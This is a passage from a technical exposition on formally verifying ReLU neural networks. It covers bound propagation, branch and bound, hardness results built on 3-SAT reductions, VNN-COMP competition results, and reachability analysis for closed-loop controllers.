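If d = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0. If d = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z. The constraints therefore describe the network exactly, so the solver can maximise y and return both the maximum and an input that produces it. For the worked network, it would return y = 2.

Solvers usually begin by letting d take any value between 0 and 1, because this makes the problem much easier. For a ReLU in the worked network, the constraints become h ≤ 2d and h ≤ z + 2 − 2d. They allow the largest h when d = (z + 2)/4, which gives h ≤ 0.5z + 1. This is the same line as before, so the solver starts with the bound y ≤ 3 and has to split on d to tighten it.

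The encoding also needs l and u in advance, and loose values make the first step nearly useless. With −100 and 100 instead of −2 and 2, the encoding would still be correct, but the relaxed limit would be y ≤ 101. A common way to get tighter values is to pass intervals or linear bounds through the network first.

A mixed-integer solver is complete, but it returns "unknown" if it reaches its time limit, which can happen even on small networks. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran such a solver on a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, trained in the ordinary way to read handwritten digits. They allowed each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to change by up to 0.03, and gave the solver an hour. The solver showed that the network could fail on 20% of the test images, proved it robust on 51%, and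 left 28% undecided.

The result depended strongly on training. When Salman and colleagues trained a network of the same shape with a method designed to keep linear bounds tight, the solver reached an answer for every image, even with changes of up to 0.1. But this network made mistakes on 4.1% of unaltered images, compared with 2.1% for the earlier network.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Linear bounds take much less computation than case splitting, and better lines can make some of the splitting unnecessary. But methods that treat each ReLU separately can only improve their bounds up to a limit, known as the convex relaxation barrier.

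For an unstable ReLU, the tightest linear bounds on h in terms of z alone are h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and an upper bound given by the line joining the ends of the graph. These bounds form a triangle, which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Convexity makes the problem easy to solve, but a convex region around the bent graph also includes points that the real network can never produce.

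In the worked network, one such point is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, h₁ = 1.5 and h₂ = 1.5. Both z₁ and z₂ equal 1, so each real ReLU would output 1, but the triangle allows any value from 1 to 1.5. A total of 3 therefore satisfies every constraint, so no choice of lines within the triangles can prove a limit below 3, however much computing time is used.

Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of published verifiers faces this barrier, including methods that solve the mathematical dual of the problem. To measure its effect, they computed the best possible bound of this kind on a range of networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. On the ordinary digit network above, a fast method proved robustness on 24% of the images and the best possible relaxation on 34%. The mixed-integer solver had proved it on 51%. Many of the failed proofs were therefore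 due to the relaxation rather than the network.

The barrier applies to methods that describe a ReLU only through the sum z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it with tighter bounds on single neurons, which use the separate inputs that make up the sum. The worked network shows why this helps. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 + x₂, and since x₂ is at least −1, 1 + x₂ is never negative. Therefore h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. The same argument gives h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, and adding the two gives

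y ≤ (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2.

This is the exact maximum, found without case splitting, which is rarely possible for larger networks. The tighter bounds prove substantially more properties in the experiments, but they are approximations, so the verifier can still return "unknown".

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Splitting also overcomes the barrier, because it removes the bends that the triangles approximate. Branch and bound combines splitting with bounds that are quick to compute. The verifier keeps a list of unsettled cases, takes one, splits it and computes a bound for each part. It discards the parts whose bounds prove the specification and returns the others to the list. The proof is complete when the list is empty. The verifier can also evaluate the network at actual inputs, and it stops if one of them violates the specification.

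Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex and several other verifiers are special cases of this scheme, differing in how they split, how they compute bounds and which case they take next. A verifier can split the input region instead of the neurons. In the worked network, cutting the range of x₁ at 0 and 0.5 makes three strips, and recalculating the linear bounds in each gives limits of about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4. All three are below 2.5, so this also proves the specification. This method can work well for a network with few inputs. It is impractical for a camera image with 1.8 million values, because halving each range once would create 2^1,800,000 boxes, so verifiers for image networks usually split neurons.

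The verifier may have to compute bounds for hundreds of thousands of cases, so it has to handle each one quickly. A method called CROWN starts from the output and works backwards, replacing each unstable ReLU with a straight line until only the inputs remain. To find an upper limit on y, it uses the upper line for each ReLU whose output has a positive weight, and a lower line h ≥ αz, with α anywhere between 0 and 1, where the weight is negative. The result is a linear formula in the inputs, like x₁ + 2 in the worked network, and its maximum over the region is easy to compute. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

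CROWN alone cannot use the conditions that define a case. Suppose the network in the worked example had a third ReLU whose input was x₁. When h₁ and h₂ are both off, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. Adding these gives x₁ ≤ 0, so the third ReLU must also be off. But CROWN would use only the original limit, x₁ ≤ 1, and so treat the third ReLU as unstable.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this by giving each condition a multiplier β, which must not be negative. In the example,

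x₁ ≤ x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂).

Both expressions in brackets are zero or negative in this case, so subtracting them never lowers the right-hand side, and the inequality holds for any permitted β₁ and β₂. If β₁ and β₂ are both 0, the bound is 1, as in CROWN. If they are both 0.5, all the terms on the right cancel and the bound is 0.

The program adjusts the α and β values step by step to make the bound as tight as possible. Every permitted choice gives a valid bound, so stopping early can leave the bound looser but not false. Once the program has split every unstable neuron, the best bound is exact, which makes the method complete. If the conditions of a case contradict each other, the bound can improve without limit, and the program uses this to detect that the case contains no inputs.

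Wang and colleagues tested the method on three networks that classify small colour photographs, with 100 queries per network and a one-hour limit per query. On the first network, an older branch-and-bound verifier that used a linear-programming solver took 39 minutes per query on average and timed out on 36% of queries. The new method took two minutes and timed out on 3%. It examined about 200 times as many cases on average, so the improvement came from handling each case much faster.

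The resulting tool, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition in 2025. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), it now also uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks and handles many functions besides the ReLU. The user supplies a network, a specification and a time limit, and the tool returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for "unknown", and it deducts 150 for a wrong answer. The large penalty is a sensible way to discourage guessing, since a verifier that is sometimes wrong is of little use.

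A user can also stop branch and bound at any time and keep the weakest bound among the unsettled branches, so a complete verifier can serve as an incomplete one. A split may leave the overall bound unchanged. In the worked network, the overall bound is still 3 after the first split, because one of the two branches has a bound of 3. The second split lowers it to 2.

The benefit of the extra computation depends on the network. On one digit-reading network trained on adversarial examples, plain CROWN took a tenth of a second per image and proved robustness on 1% of 200 test images. Branch and bound with the β multipliers took 21 seconds per image and proved it on 70.5%. Attacks failed on 76.5%, so 6% of the images remained undecided, with neither a proof of robustness nor a successful attack. On a similarly trained network that classifies small colour photographs, the full method proved robustness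 on 46.5% of the test images and attacks failed on 65%, which left 18.5% undecided.

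## Why verifying a whole network is hard in theory

A complete verifier can run out of time on a network with only a few hundred neurons. Branch and bound now settles many queries that defeated earlier tools, but no algorithm can settle every query quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. This result comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

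### NP, coNP and reductions

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Such an algorithm runs in polynomial time, and P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. Exponential time, such as 2^n, grows much faster. For n = 100, a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes n³ steps in a thousandth of a second but takes about 40 trillion years to finish 2^n steps.

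NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks about formulas such as

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄).

Each variable is either true or false. Each bracket is a clause made up of three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Checking a given assignment is quick, but finding one that works may be much harder, since n variables have 2^n assignments. Every known algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

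coNP is the class of questions for which every "no" has short evidence of this kind. "Is this formula false under every assignment?" is one of them, because a single satisfying assignment shows that the answer is "no". A "yes" seems to need an argument that covers every assignment.

Deciding whether a network has a counterexample to its specification is an NP problem, and deciding whether it satisfies the specification is the matching coNP problem. Anyone can check a counterexample, such as an image that breaks the specification, by running the network once, but a proof that none exists may be enormous. If NP and coNP differ, as most researchers believe, some true properties of networks have no short proof in any format that a computer could check quickly.

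Researchers compare the difficulty of two problems with a reduction, a fast translation from one to the other that preserves the answer. If every 3-SAT formula can be translated this way into a verification query, a fast verifier would also be a fast 3-SAT solver. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so reducing it to another problem proves that problem NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for all of them.

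Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete when linear inequalities define the permitted inputs and the specification. Proving that no counterexample exists is therefore coNP-complete.

### Four ReLUs for each clause

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a translation from 3-SAT to ReLU networks. This is a single-author technical report, but the translation is short enough to check by hand.

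The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The literal X₁ has the value x₁, and "not X₁" has the value 1 − x₁. For a clause whose literals have values a, b and c, four ReLUs compute

y = ⅔·[max(0, a − ½) + max(0, b − ½) + max(0, c − ½)] − max(0, (a + b + c)/3 − ⅓).

Each of the first three ReLUs adds to the output when its literal is true. The fourth takes away the excess when more than one literal is true. For the clause "X₁ or X₂ or X₃", the results are:

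| Inputs | First three ReLUs | Fourth ReLU | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | ½, 0, 0 | 0 | ⅔ · ½ − 0 = ⅓ |
| (1, 1, 1) | ½, ½, ½ | ⅔ | ⅔ · 3/2 − ⅔ = ⅓ |

The output is ⅓ when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. The network for a formula adds up the outputs of all its clauses. For a formula with m clauses, the total is m/3 when an assignment makes them all true, and each false clause lowers it by ⅓.

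The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and the reduction would fail if one of these gave a higher total. None does. Let D be the sum of the distances from a, b and c to the nearest whole number. A little algebra turns the formula for y into

y = min((a + b + c)/3, ⅓) − D/3.

Suppose that every input is now rounded to 0 or 1. If the clause is true after rounding, its output is ⅓, and the formula shows that it cannot have been higher before. If the clause is false after rounding, none of its literals had a value above ½. D was then equal to a + b + c, so y was at most 0, and after rounding it is exactly 0. Rounding never lowers the output of any clause, so the network reaches its maximum at an assignment of true and false. This gives

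maximum output = (m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when the maximum is m/3, and otherwise the maximum is at most (m − 1)/3. A verifier can tell the two cases apart by checking the specification y ≤ (m − ½)/3. Rounding the inputs of any counterexample gives a satisfying assignment, and a proof of the specification proves that the formula is unsatisfiable.

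For example, negating some, all or none of the variables in "X₁ or X₂ or X₃" gives eight different clauses. No assignment satisfies all eight, because each assignment makes exactly one clause false. The network for this formula has a maximum output of 7/3, or about 2.33, so the specification y ≤ 2.5 holds. If we replace "X₁ or X₂ or X₃" with a second copy of one of the other clauses, setting all three variables to false satisfies the formula. The maximum rises to 8/3, or about 2.67, and the specification fails. Each network has only 32 ReLUs and three inputs, so it is easy to try all eight assignments, but a formula with 300 variables has 2^300 assignments.

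Soltanalian also tested the identity on 18 random formulas, whose networks had 72 to 188 ReLUs. The maximum found by a mixed-integer solver matched the formula each time, apart from tiny rounding errors.

### How the result developed

In the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, Katz and colleagues stated that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The claim was right, but Sälzer and Lange's *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) identified gaps in both halves of the proof. That paper is an expanded version of their *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

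To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it. But an input is a list of real numbers, which can have any number of digits, so this check is fast only if some counterexample is short to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are on and which are off. This determines whether each ReLU outputs its input or 0, so the query becomes a linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities solvable in polynomial time. Any linear program that has a solution also has a short one, which fills the gap in the original argument.

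The other half of the proof, which reduces 3-SAT to verification, needs a way to exclude inputs between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues used a small check network meant to accept only inputs within a small distance ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange point out that it also accepts 2ε. Their replacement uses two ReLUs to compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues also repaired this half in a later version of their paper.

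Sälzer and Lange then showed that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also remains NP-hard when the network's weights and constants can take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Practical networks are more complex than these.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that the difficulty does not depend on the shape or size of the input region. They start with a set of points joined by links, where each link has a positive or negative weight w. The question is whether someone can divide the points into two groups so that the links between the groups have a positive total weight. This problem is NP-complete, and a network with one hidden layer can represent it by computing

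y = sum of w·|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all links between points i and j.

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs. If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, y is the total weight between the groups. The network has no added constants, so halving every input halves the output. If y is positive anywhere, it is therefore positive at inputs arbitrarily close to the origin, and adding constants to the network can move the origin to the centre of any chosen region. Verification is thus coNP-hard on every region that contains a ball of inputs, however small. Shrinking the region can speed up a proof, as it did for Reluplex, but it is not guaranteed to do so for every network.

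### Random noise and approximate answers

The hard networks above use simple numbers, such as ½ and ⅓. The weights of a trained network are less regular, so small random changes to every weight might make the hard cases disappear. Something similar happens with the simplex method, which can take exponential time on specially constructed problems but is fast on average after small random changes to them.

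Soltanalian argues that adding random noise to a network does not make exact verification tractable. His networks have weights and constants between −1 and 1, and he adds noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, to each. He concludes that no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time, averaged over the noise, for every starting network. This assumes, as is widely believed, that randomised algorithms cannot solve every NP problem in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

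Noise in thousands of weights could add up and reverse the answer, so the proof needs a wide gap between safe and unsafe networks. A 2001 theorem by Johan Håstad provides this gap by showing that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least 10% of the clauses false. In the clause encoding, the maximum output is m/3 for satisfiable formulas and at most 0.3m for the others. A threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side. By Soltanalian's bound, the noise moves the output by at most about 0.009m on average. The margin and the noise both grow in proportion to m, so the margin stays larger, and the probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8).

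This theorem calls for more caution than the clause encoding because its proof is much longer and Soltanalian acknowledges substantial use of language models in exploring it and drafting the manuscript. He also says the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating a network's maximum within any constant factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. The reason is that deciding whether the link-weight network's maximum is positive is already NP-hard. That maximum is never negative, because the network outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0. A fast method that guaranteed an upper limit no more than a million times the true maximum would have to return 0 when the maximum was 0 and a positive number otherwise, so it would decide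 whether the maximum is positive. Incomplete verifiers compute upper limits instead of exact maxima. If P ≠ NP, then for any chosen factor, every fast incomplete verifier must give bounds that are off by more than that factor on some networks.

### Unstable neurons

NP-hardness means that some ReLU networks are hard to verify, but the result does not show which features make them hard. The most direct measure of difficulty is the number of unstable neurons, which can be either on or off within the input region. An activation pattern specifies whether each neuron is on or off. If k neurons are unstable, there are at most 2^k possible patterns, and the verifier can settle each one with a linear program.

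A stable ReLU behaves like linear arithmetic, so only unstable neurons add to the number of patterns. Ten unstable neurons give at most 1,024 patterns, which is manageable even if the network has a million stable ones, but a hundred give up to 2^100. Sälzer and Lange make the general point that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network grows.

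The limit of 2^k is often far too high, because many patterns require contradictory conditions. For example, no input can satisfy both x₁ > 0.6 and x₁ < 0.4, so a pattern that requires both is empty. A verifier can skip empty patterns, and the number of input variables limits how many nonempty patterns can exist.

### The number of inputs

With two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line in the input plane. The lines of 300 such ReLUs cut the plane into at most 45,151 regions, each with a single activation pattern, so a verifier can go through them all in a reasonable time. Without this geometric limit, there could be up to 2^300 patterns.

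With d inputs, n ReLUs in one layer produce at most on the order of n^d regions. Soltanalian used this in experiments with 32 ReLUs and three inputs. The maximum must occur where three boundaries meet, so his program examined 8,436 combinations of boundaries instead of more than four billion activation patterns.

Each additional hidden layer can divide every existing region, so a network with d inputs and H hidden layers of n ReLUs has at most about n^(Hd) regions. Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer and solves linear programs in each region. Its running time is polynomial if H and d are fixed, but the exponent can be very large. The collision-avoidance networks in the Reluplex experiments had five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, so the limit is roughly 50^30, or about 10^51 regions.

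A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of n, for example by running in time 2^d·n³. With five inputs and 1,000 neurons, it would take about 3 × 10^10 steps, whereas an n^d algorithm would take 10^15. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues proved that verification is very unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable, even for networks with one hidden layer.

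Their proof uses the problem of picking one person from each of k groups so that everyone picked knows everyone else. Researchers have good reason to think that the time needed to solve this problem must grow roughly like the number of people raised to a power proportional to k. Froese and colleagues translate the problem into a network with only k inputs, one for each group. They give each person a number, chosen so that no two pairs of people have the same sum, which lets the sum of two inputs identify a pair. If a suitable choice of people exists, the network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2, which is one for each group and one for each pair of groups. If not, the maximum is at least 1 lower. For four groups, the verifier has to distinguish a maximum of 10 from a maximum of 9 or less.

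This implies that the simple method of listing regions is close to the best possible in the worst case. It assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT takes exponential time and is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Having few inputs helps more with other questions about networks. Froese, Grillo and Skutella give an algorithm for deciding whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. For d inputs, the exponential part of its running time is (d + 1)^d regardless of the number of neurons, which is 7,776 when d is five.

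The brake's camera has 1.8 million input values, so n^d is useless as a limit and 2^k is the better one. But only the inputs that the query allows to vary independently count. If engineers ask only what happens when the brightness and contrast of one photograph change, the query has two inputs, however many pixels the photograph has. A local robustness query that lets every pixel change separately does not reduce the number of inputs.

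### Depth

A network with one input and one hidden layer is easy to verify because n ReLUs divide the input range into at most n + 1 straight pieces. This is why five evaluations were enough for the made-up network N(x) in the first section. Adding layers can make verification harder because each layer can fold the input range over itself.

For example, two ReLUs can compute

T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½).

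As x goes from 0 to 1, T(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Passing the output through a second copy of T makes it rise and fall twice, and each further copy doubles the number of peaks. Ten copies use 20 ReLUs and produce 1,024 straight pieces, whereas a single layer of 20 ReLUs would produce at most 21.

A network with many pieces is not necessarily hard to verify, since the pieces in this example follow an obvious pattern. Froese and colleagues proved the stronger result that, when the number of layers is unlimited, deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input. They also show that, for a fixed number of inputs, the exponent of the running time must grow in proportion to the number of layers, again assuming the exponential time hypothesis. So limiting only the number of inputs or only the number of layers does not make verification easy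 in general.

### Other architectures

The NP-completeness result does not depend on the exact shape of the ReLU. Sälzer and Lange show that deciding whether a counterexample exists is still in NP if the network uses any piecewise linear activation functions. The evidence then records which linear piece each neuron is on, rather than only whether the neuron is on or off.

Many networks use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, such as the sigmoid, which rises in an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A smooth curve cannot be divided into a finite number of straight pieces, and an exact query contains exponential functions that a linear program cannot handle. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) remarks that verification with smooth functions is at least as hard as with ReLUs and that its exact complexity is unsettled.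 The paper does not prove this, and the hardness result it cites concerns training, not verification. The uncertainty is real, however, because mathematicians do not know whether any algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that involves the exponential function.

Some questions about transformers, the networks behind most language models, are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always give the right answer, however long it runs. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders, a type of transformer that reads a whole sequence, such as the words of a sentence, and produces a result. It shows that, for encoders as theorists usually define them, whether a given encoder accepts at least one input is undecidable.

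Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, and this restriction makes the question decidable. Sälzer and colleagues identify cases that are still NEXPTIME-hard. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the evidence may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. It is proven that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXPTIME-hard problem, whereas the same claim about NP-hard problems depends on the unproven conjecture that P ≠ NP.

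A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds part of its output back in at the next step. Bollig's lecture notes include the result that it is undecidable whether a recurrent network accepts any sequence at all (the emptiness problem). Unlike a feed-forward network, a recurrent network can keep computing for as long as the sequence lasts. If its numbers have unlimited precision, they can also serve as unlimited memory, and the network can then imitate any computer program. Limiting the length of the sequence makes the problem decidable, because the verifier can treat each step as another layer, though the resulting network may be very deep.

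### Why parameter count is a poor measure

People usually measure a neural network's size by its number of parameters. More parameters make each step of a verifier slower, because larger matrices take longer to multiply, but the parameter count is a poor guide to how many steps the verifier will need.

The clause encoding turns a formula with 1,000 clauses into a network with 4,000 ReLUs and about 14,000 parameters. That network is tiny by modern standards, but verifying it is as hard as solving the formula. A network with a billion parameters, however, is easy to verify on a region where every neuron is stable, because it is linear there.

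The number of neurons can also differ greatly from the number of parameters. A convolutional layer, common in image networks, applies the same small filter at every position in the image. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights and one constant. On the brake's 1,000 by 600 pixel images, these 28 parameters feed about 600,000 ReLUs, any of which could be unstable.

Two networks with the same architecture can differ in how hard they are to verify. Salman and colleagues found this when they trained one of two such networks to keep linear bounds tight.

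Memory use does not follow parameter count closely either. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network whose main weight matrix took up about 4 gigabytes. With 2,048 inputs processed together, memory use peaked at almost 27 gigabytes on a single graphics processor. When they ran branch and bound, the main limit was the memory for the adjustable slopes that the verifier stores for each neuron, not for the weights.

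### What hardness does not show

These theorems concern the worst case. NP-hardness means that, if P ≠ NP, no algorithm can verify every network quickly, but one could still be fast on most networks people care about. The proofs use networks built to encode 3-SAT problems rather than networks trained for practical tasks such as braking. The theorems also describe how running time grows with network size, so they cannot establish that any particular network is too hard to verify.

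3-SAT is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely use programs that solve large formulas from chip design and other fields, so theoretical hardness alone is not a reason to give up on verifying networks. Katz and colleagues make this comparison in presenting Reluplex, which often had to split only a small share of the ReLUs.

Developers can also choose networks that are easier to verify. Soltanalian lists several conditions under which his theorem does not rule out fast exact methods, including few unstable neurons, a fixed number of inputs, and training that leaves a wide margin between right and wrong answers. Another is monotonicity, which means that raising any input never lowers the output. Over a box of inputs, a monotone network's output is largest at the corner where every input is highest, so a verifier can find the maximum by evaluating the network once.

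Froese and colleagues found a similar benefit in input-convex networks, whose weights after the first layer cannot be negative. One standard measure of how sharply a network's output can change is NP-hard to compute for ReLU networks in general, but it can be computed in polynomial time for input-convex ones.

Such restrictions limit what a network can learn. A monotone network would be poorly suited to recognising pedestrians, because making a pixel brighter can make a person either easier or harder to see. Training for tight bounds is more flexible, but it can reduce accuracy, as it did in Salman and colleagues' comparison. Whether a proof is worth the lost accuracy depends on the application.

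## What verifiers can prove in practice

The hardness theorems leave open how well verifiers do on the networks engineers give them. The best public evidence comes from two annual competitions. VNN-COMP tests verifiers mostly on standalone networks, and ARCH-COMP has a category for networks that control a physical system in a closed loop.

### VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP groups related queries into benchmarks and gives each query a time limit, typically between 20 seconds and a few minutes. A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one. The organisers then rescale the totals so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. A benchmark with 12 queries therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

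Eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew, leaving seven ranked tools. Kaulen and colleagues report results on 16 regular-track benchmarks, which the participants chose by vote, and 9 extended-track benchmarks. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular-track queries (95%), with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, settled 2,437.

The 95% figure does not reliably predict whether a verifier will succeed on a new network. One benchmark of small text classifiers supplies 1,080 of the queries, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. Of the 124 queries it did not settle, 123 come from three image-classification benchmarks. The teams also propose many of the benchmarks, and some remove queries that are too easy before submitting them. The tools' developers choose the settings, so the results show how well verifiers perform when experts configure them.

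Verifiers have clearly improved since Reluplex. VNN-COMP includes 186 queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, based on the original ten properties. Some of these queries originally took days or never finished. In 2025 the limit was 116 seconds per query, and three tools settled all 186. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement.

The 2026 competition, held in Lisbon in July, was larger. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered 13 tools, and that the two tracks contained 3,618 queries, 3,373 of them in the regular track. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, came second.

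A deliberately minimal entry called SuperSimple came ninth. It runs an adversarial attack, then tries two versions of bound propagation, and stops if neither works. It finished ahead of nnenum, the 2020 winner, though nnenum entered only half of the regular benchmarks, which lowered its score. SuperSimple is meant partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to measure progress.

### What size means

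People often ask how large a network verifiers can handle. The 2025 results show why no single number answers this:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Queries | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 18 |
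| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 129 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 |

The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but most of their weights are zero and they have only two inputs. A verifier can divide the input square into small pieces and settle each one. Five of the seven tools, including one that only samples, settled all 32 queries.

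VGG16 is a real image classifier from 2014 and the largest network in the competition. Some of its queries allow every value in the image to change, but others allow only a single pixel to change. Changing one pixel affects only the neurons whose filters cover it, so most neurons in the early layers stay the same. A claim that someone has "verified a network with 138 million parameters" could therefore mean only that changing one pixel of one photograph does not change the network's answer.

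The transformers are at the other extreme, with less than a thousandth of the parameters of VGG16. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. One has two layers and the other has three. They classify about 60% of small photographs correctly, whereas good networks for this task exceed 95%. The queries let each pixel value change by one brightness level. The team first removed most images on which an attack succeeded or a simple bound was enough for a proof, and its verifier proved 125 of the remaining 200.

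The benchmark closest to the brake's camera uses a network that draws boxes around objects in an image. It replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one and uses images of 52 by 52 pixels. The specification requires at least one box to keep detecting the same object when the pixels change slightly. α,β-CROWN proved this in 61 of 72 queries. This is a useful property for a brake, though the brake's camera has over 200 times as many pixels.

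Another benchmark, Relusplitter, tests the idea that unstable neurons make verification hard. It rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function with more unstable neurons. For example, suppose that z always lies between 1 and 3, so that max(0, z) = z and the ReLU is stable. The same value is also

z = 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z),

and both of these ReLUs are unstable. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the queries, the French tool PyRAT 35%, and nnenum 11%.

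### More graphics processors

Most of the leading verifiers run on one graphics processor, whose memory limits the size of the networks they can handle. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to remove this limit by adapting two techniques for training large models on many processors. They tested both techniques on two processors.

In the first technique, each processor does half of each matrix multiplication. This cut peak memory per processor almost in half for a network with one very wide hidden layer. But for deeper networks, the program had to use plain intervals for some neurons to avoid constant communication between the processors. The bounds remained valid but became much looser. On a six-layer network they moved by almost 800, which makes them useless for most specifications.

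In the second technique, each processor stores half of every weight matrix and assembles the full matrix just before using it. The bounds are bitwise identical to those from a single processor. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on networks with at least 4,096 neurons per layer.

Neither result helps much with complete verification, where the adjustable slopes need far more memory than the weights. In one test the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes, so splitting the weights saved nothing and the extra communication added 4 megabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin traced an apparent 27-fold advantage in early runs to the two set-ups processing different workloads. They conclude that the next step is to split the slopes. That would provide more memory but would not reduce the number of cases.

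### Following a set of states through time

To prove that the brake keeps its distance, a verifier has to analyse the whole loop. It does this by computing the reachable set, which contains every state the system can enter from a given set of starting states.

Suppose that the controller reads the car's state every 0.1 seconds and holds its command until the next reading. The verifier begins with a set of states, such as all distances between 30 and 31 metres and all speeds between 14 and 15 metres per second. It then repeats three steps:

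1. It uses bound propagation to enclose every command that the network could give in these states.
2. It encloses all the motion that the physical equations allow under those commands during the next 0.1 seconds, often with a polynomial and a margin for error.
3. It takes the set of states at the end of the interval as the start of the next one.

If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the whole period.

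Exact reachable sets are usually too complicated to compute, so each step produces a slightly larger set, and the next step has to include the extra states. This error can grow very quickly. Let x be the distance, in metres, between a car and its intended position behind another car. Suppose that the controller's command is u = −0.5x, which removes half of the error at each step:

next x = x + u = 0.5x.

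The controller brings any x that starts between −1 and 1 to between −0.001 and 0.001 in ten steps. A verifier that tracks x and u only as intervals first computes that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. It then adds the two intervals as if x and u were independent, which gives −1.5 to 1.5 for x after one step. After ten steps its interval for x runs from −58 to 58, which is too wide to prove anything useful about the controller.

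Better verifiers keep track of how u depends on x. If bound propagation shows that u is always within 0.1 of −0.5x, then the next x is within 0.1 of 0.5x. After ten steps the limits are about −0.2 and 0.2. That interval is still 200 times too wide, but it has stopped growing. A verifier can also split the starting set into small boxes and follow each one separately, which gives tighter limits but takes more computation.

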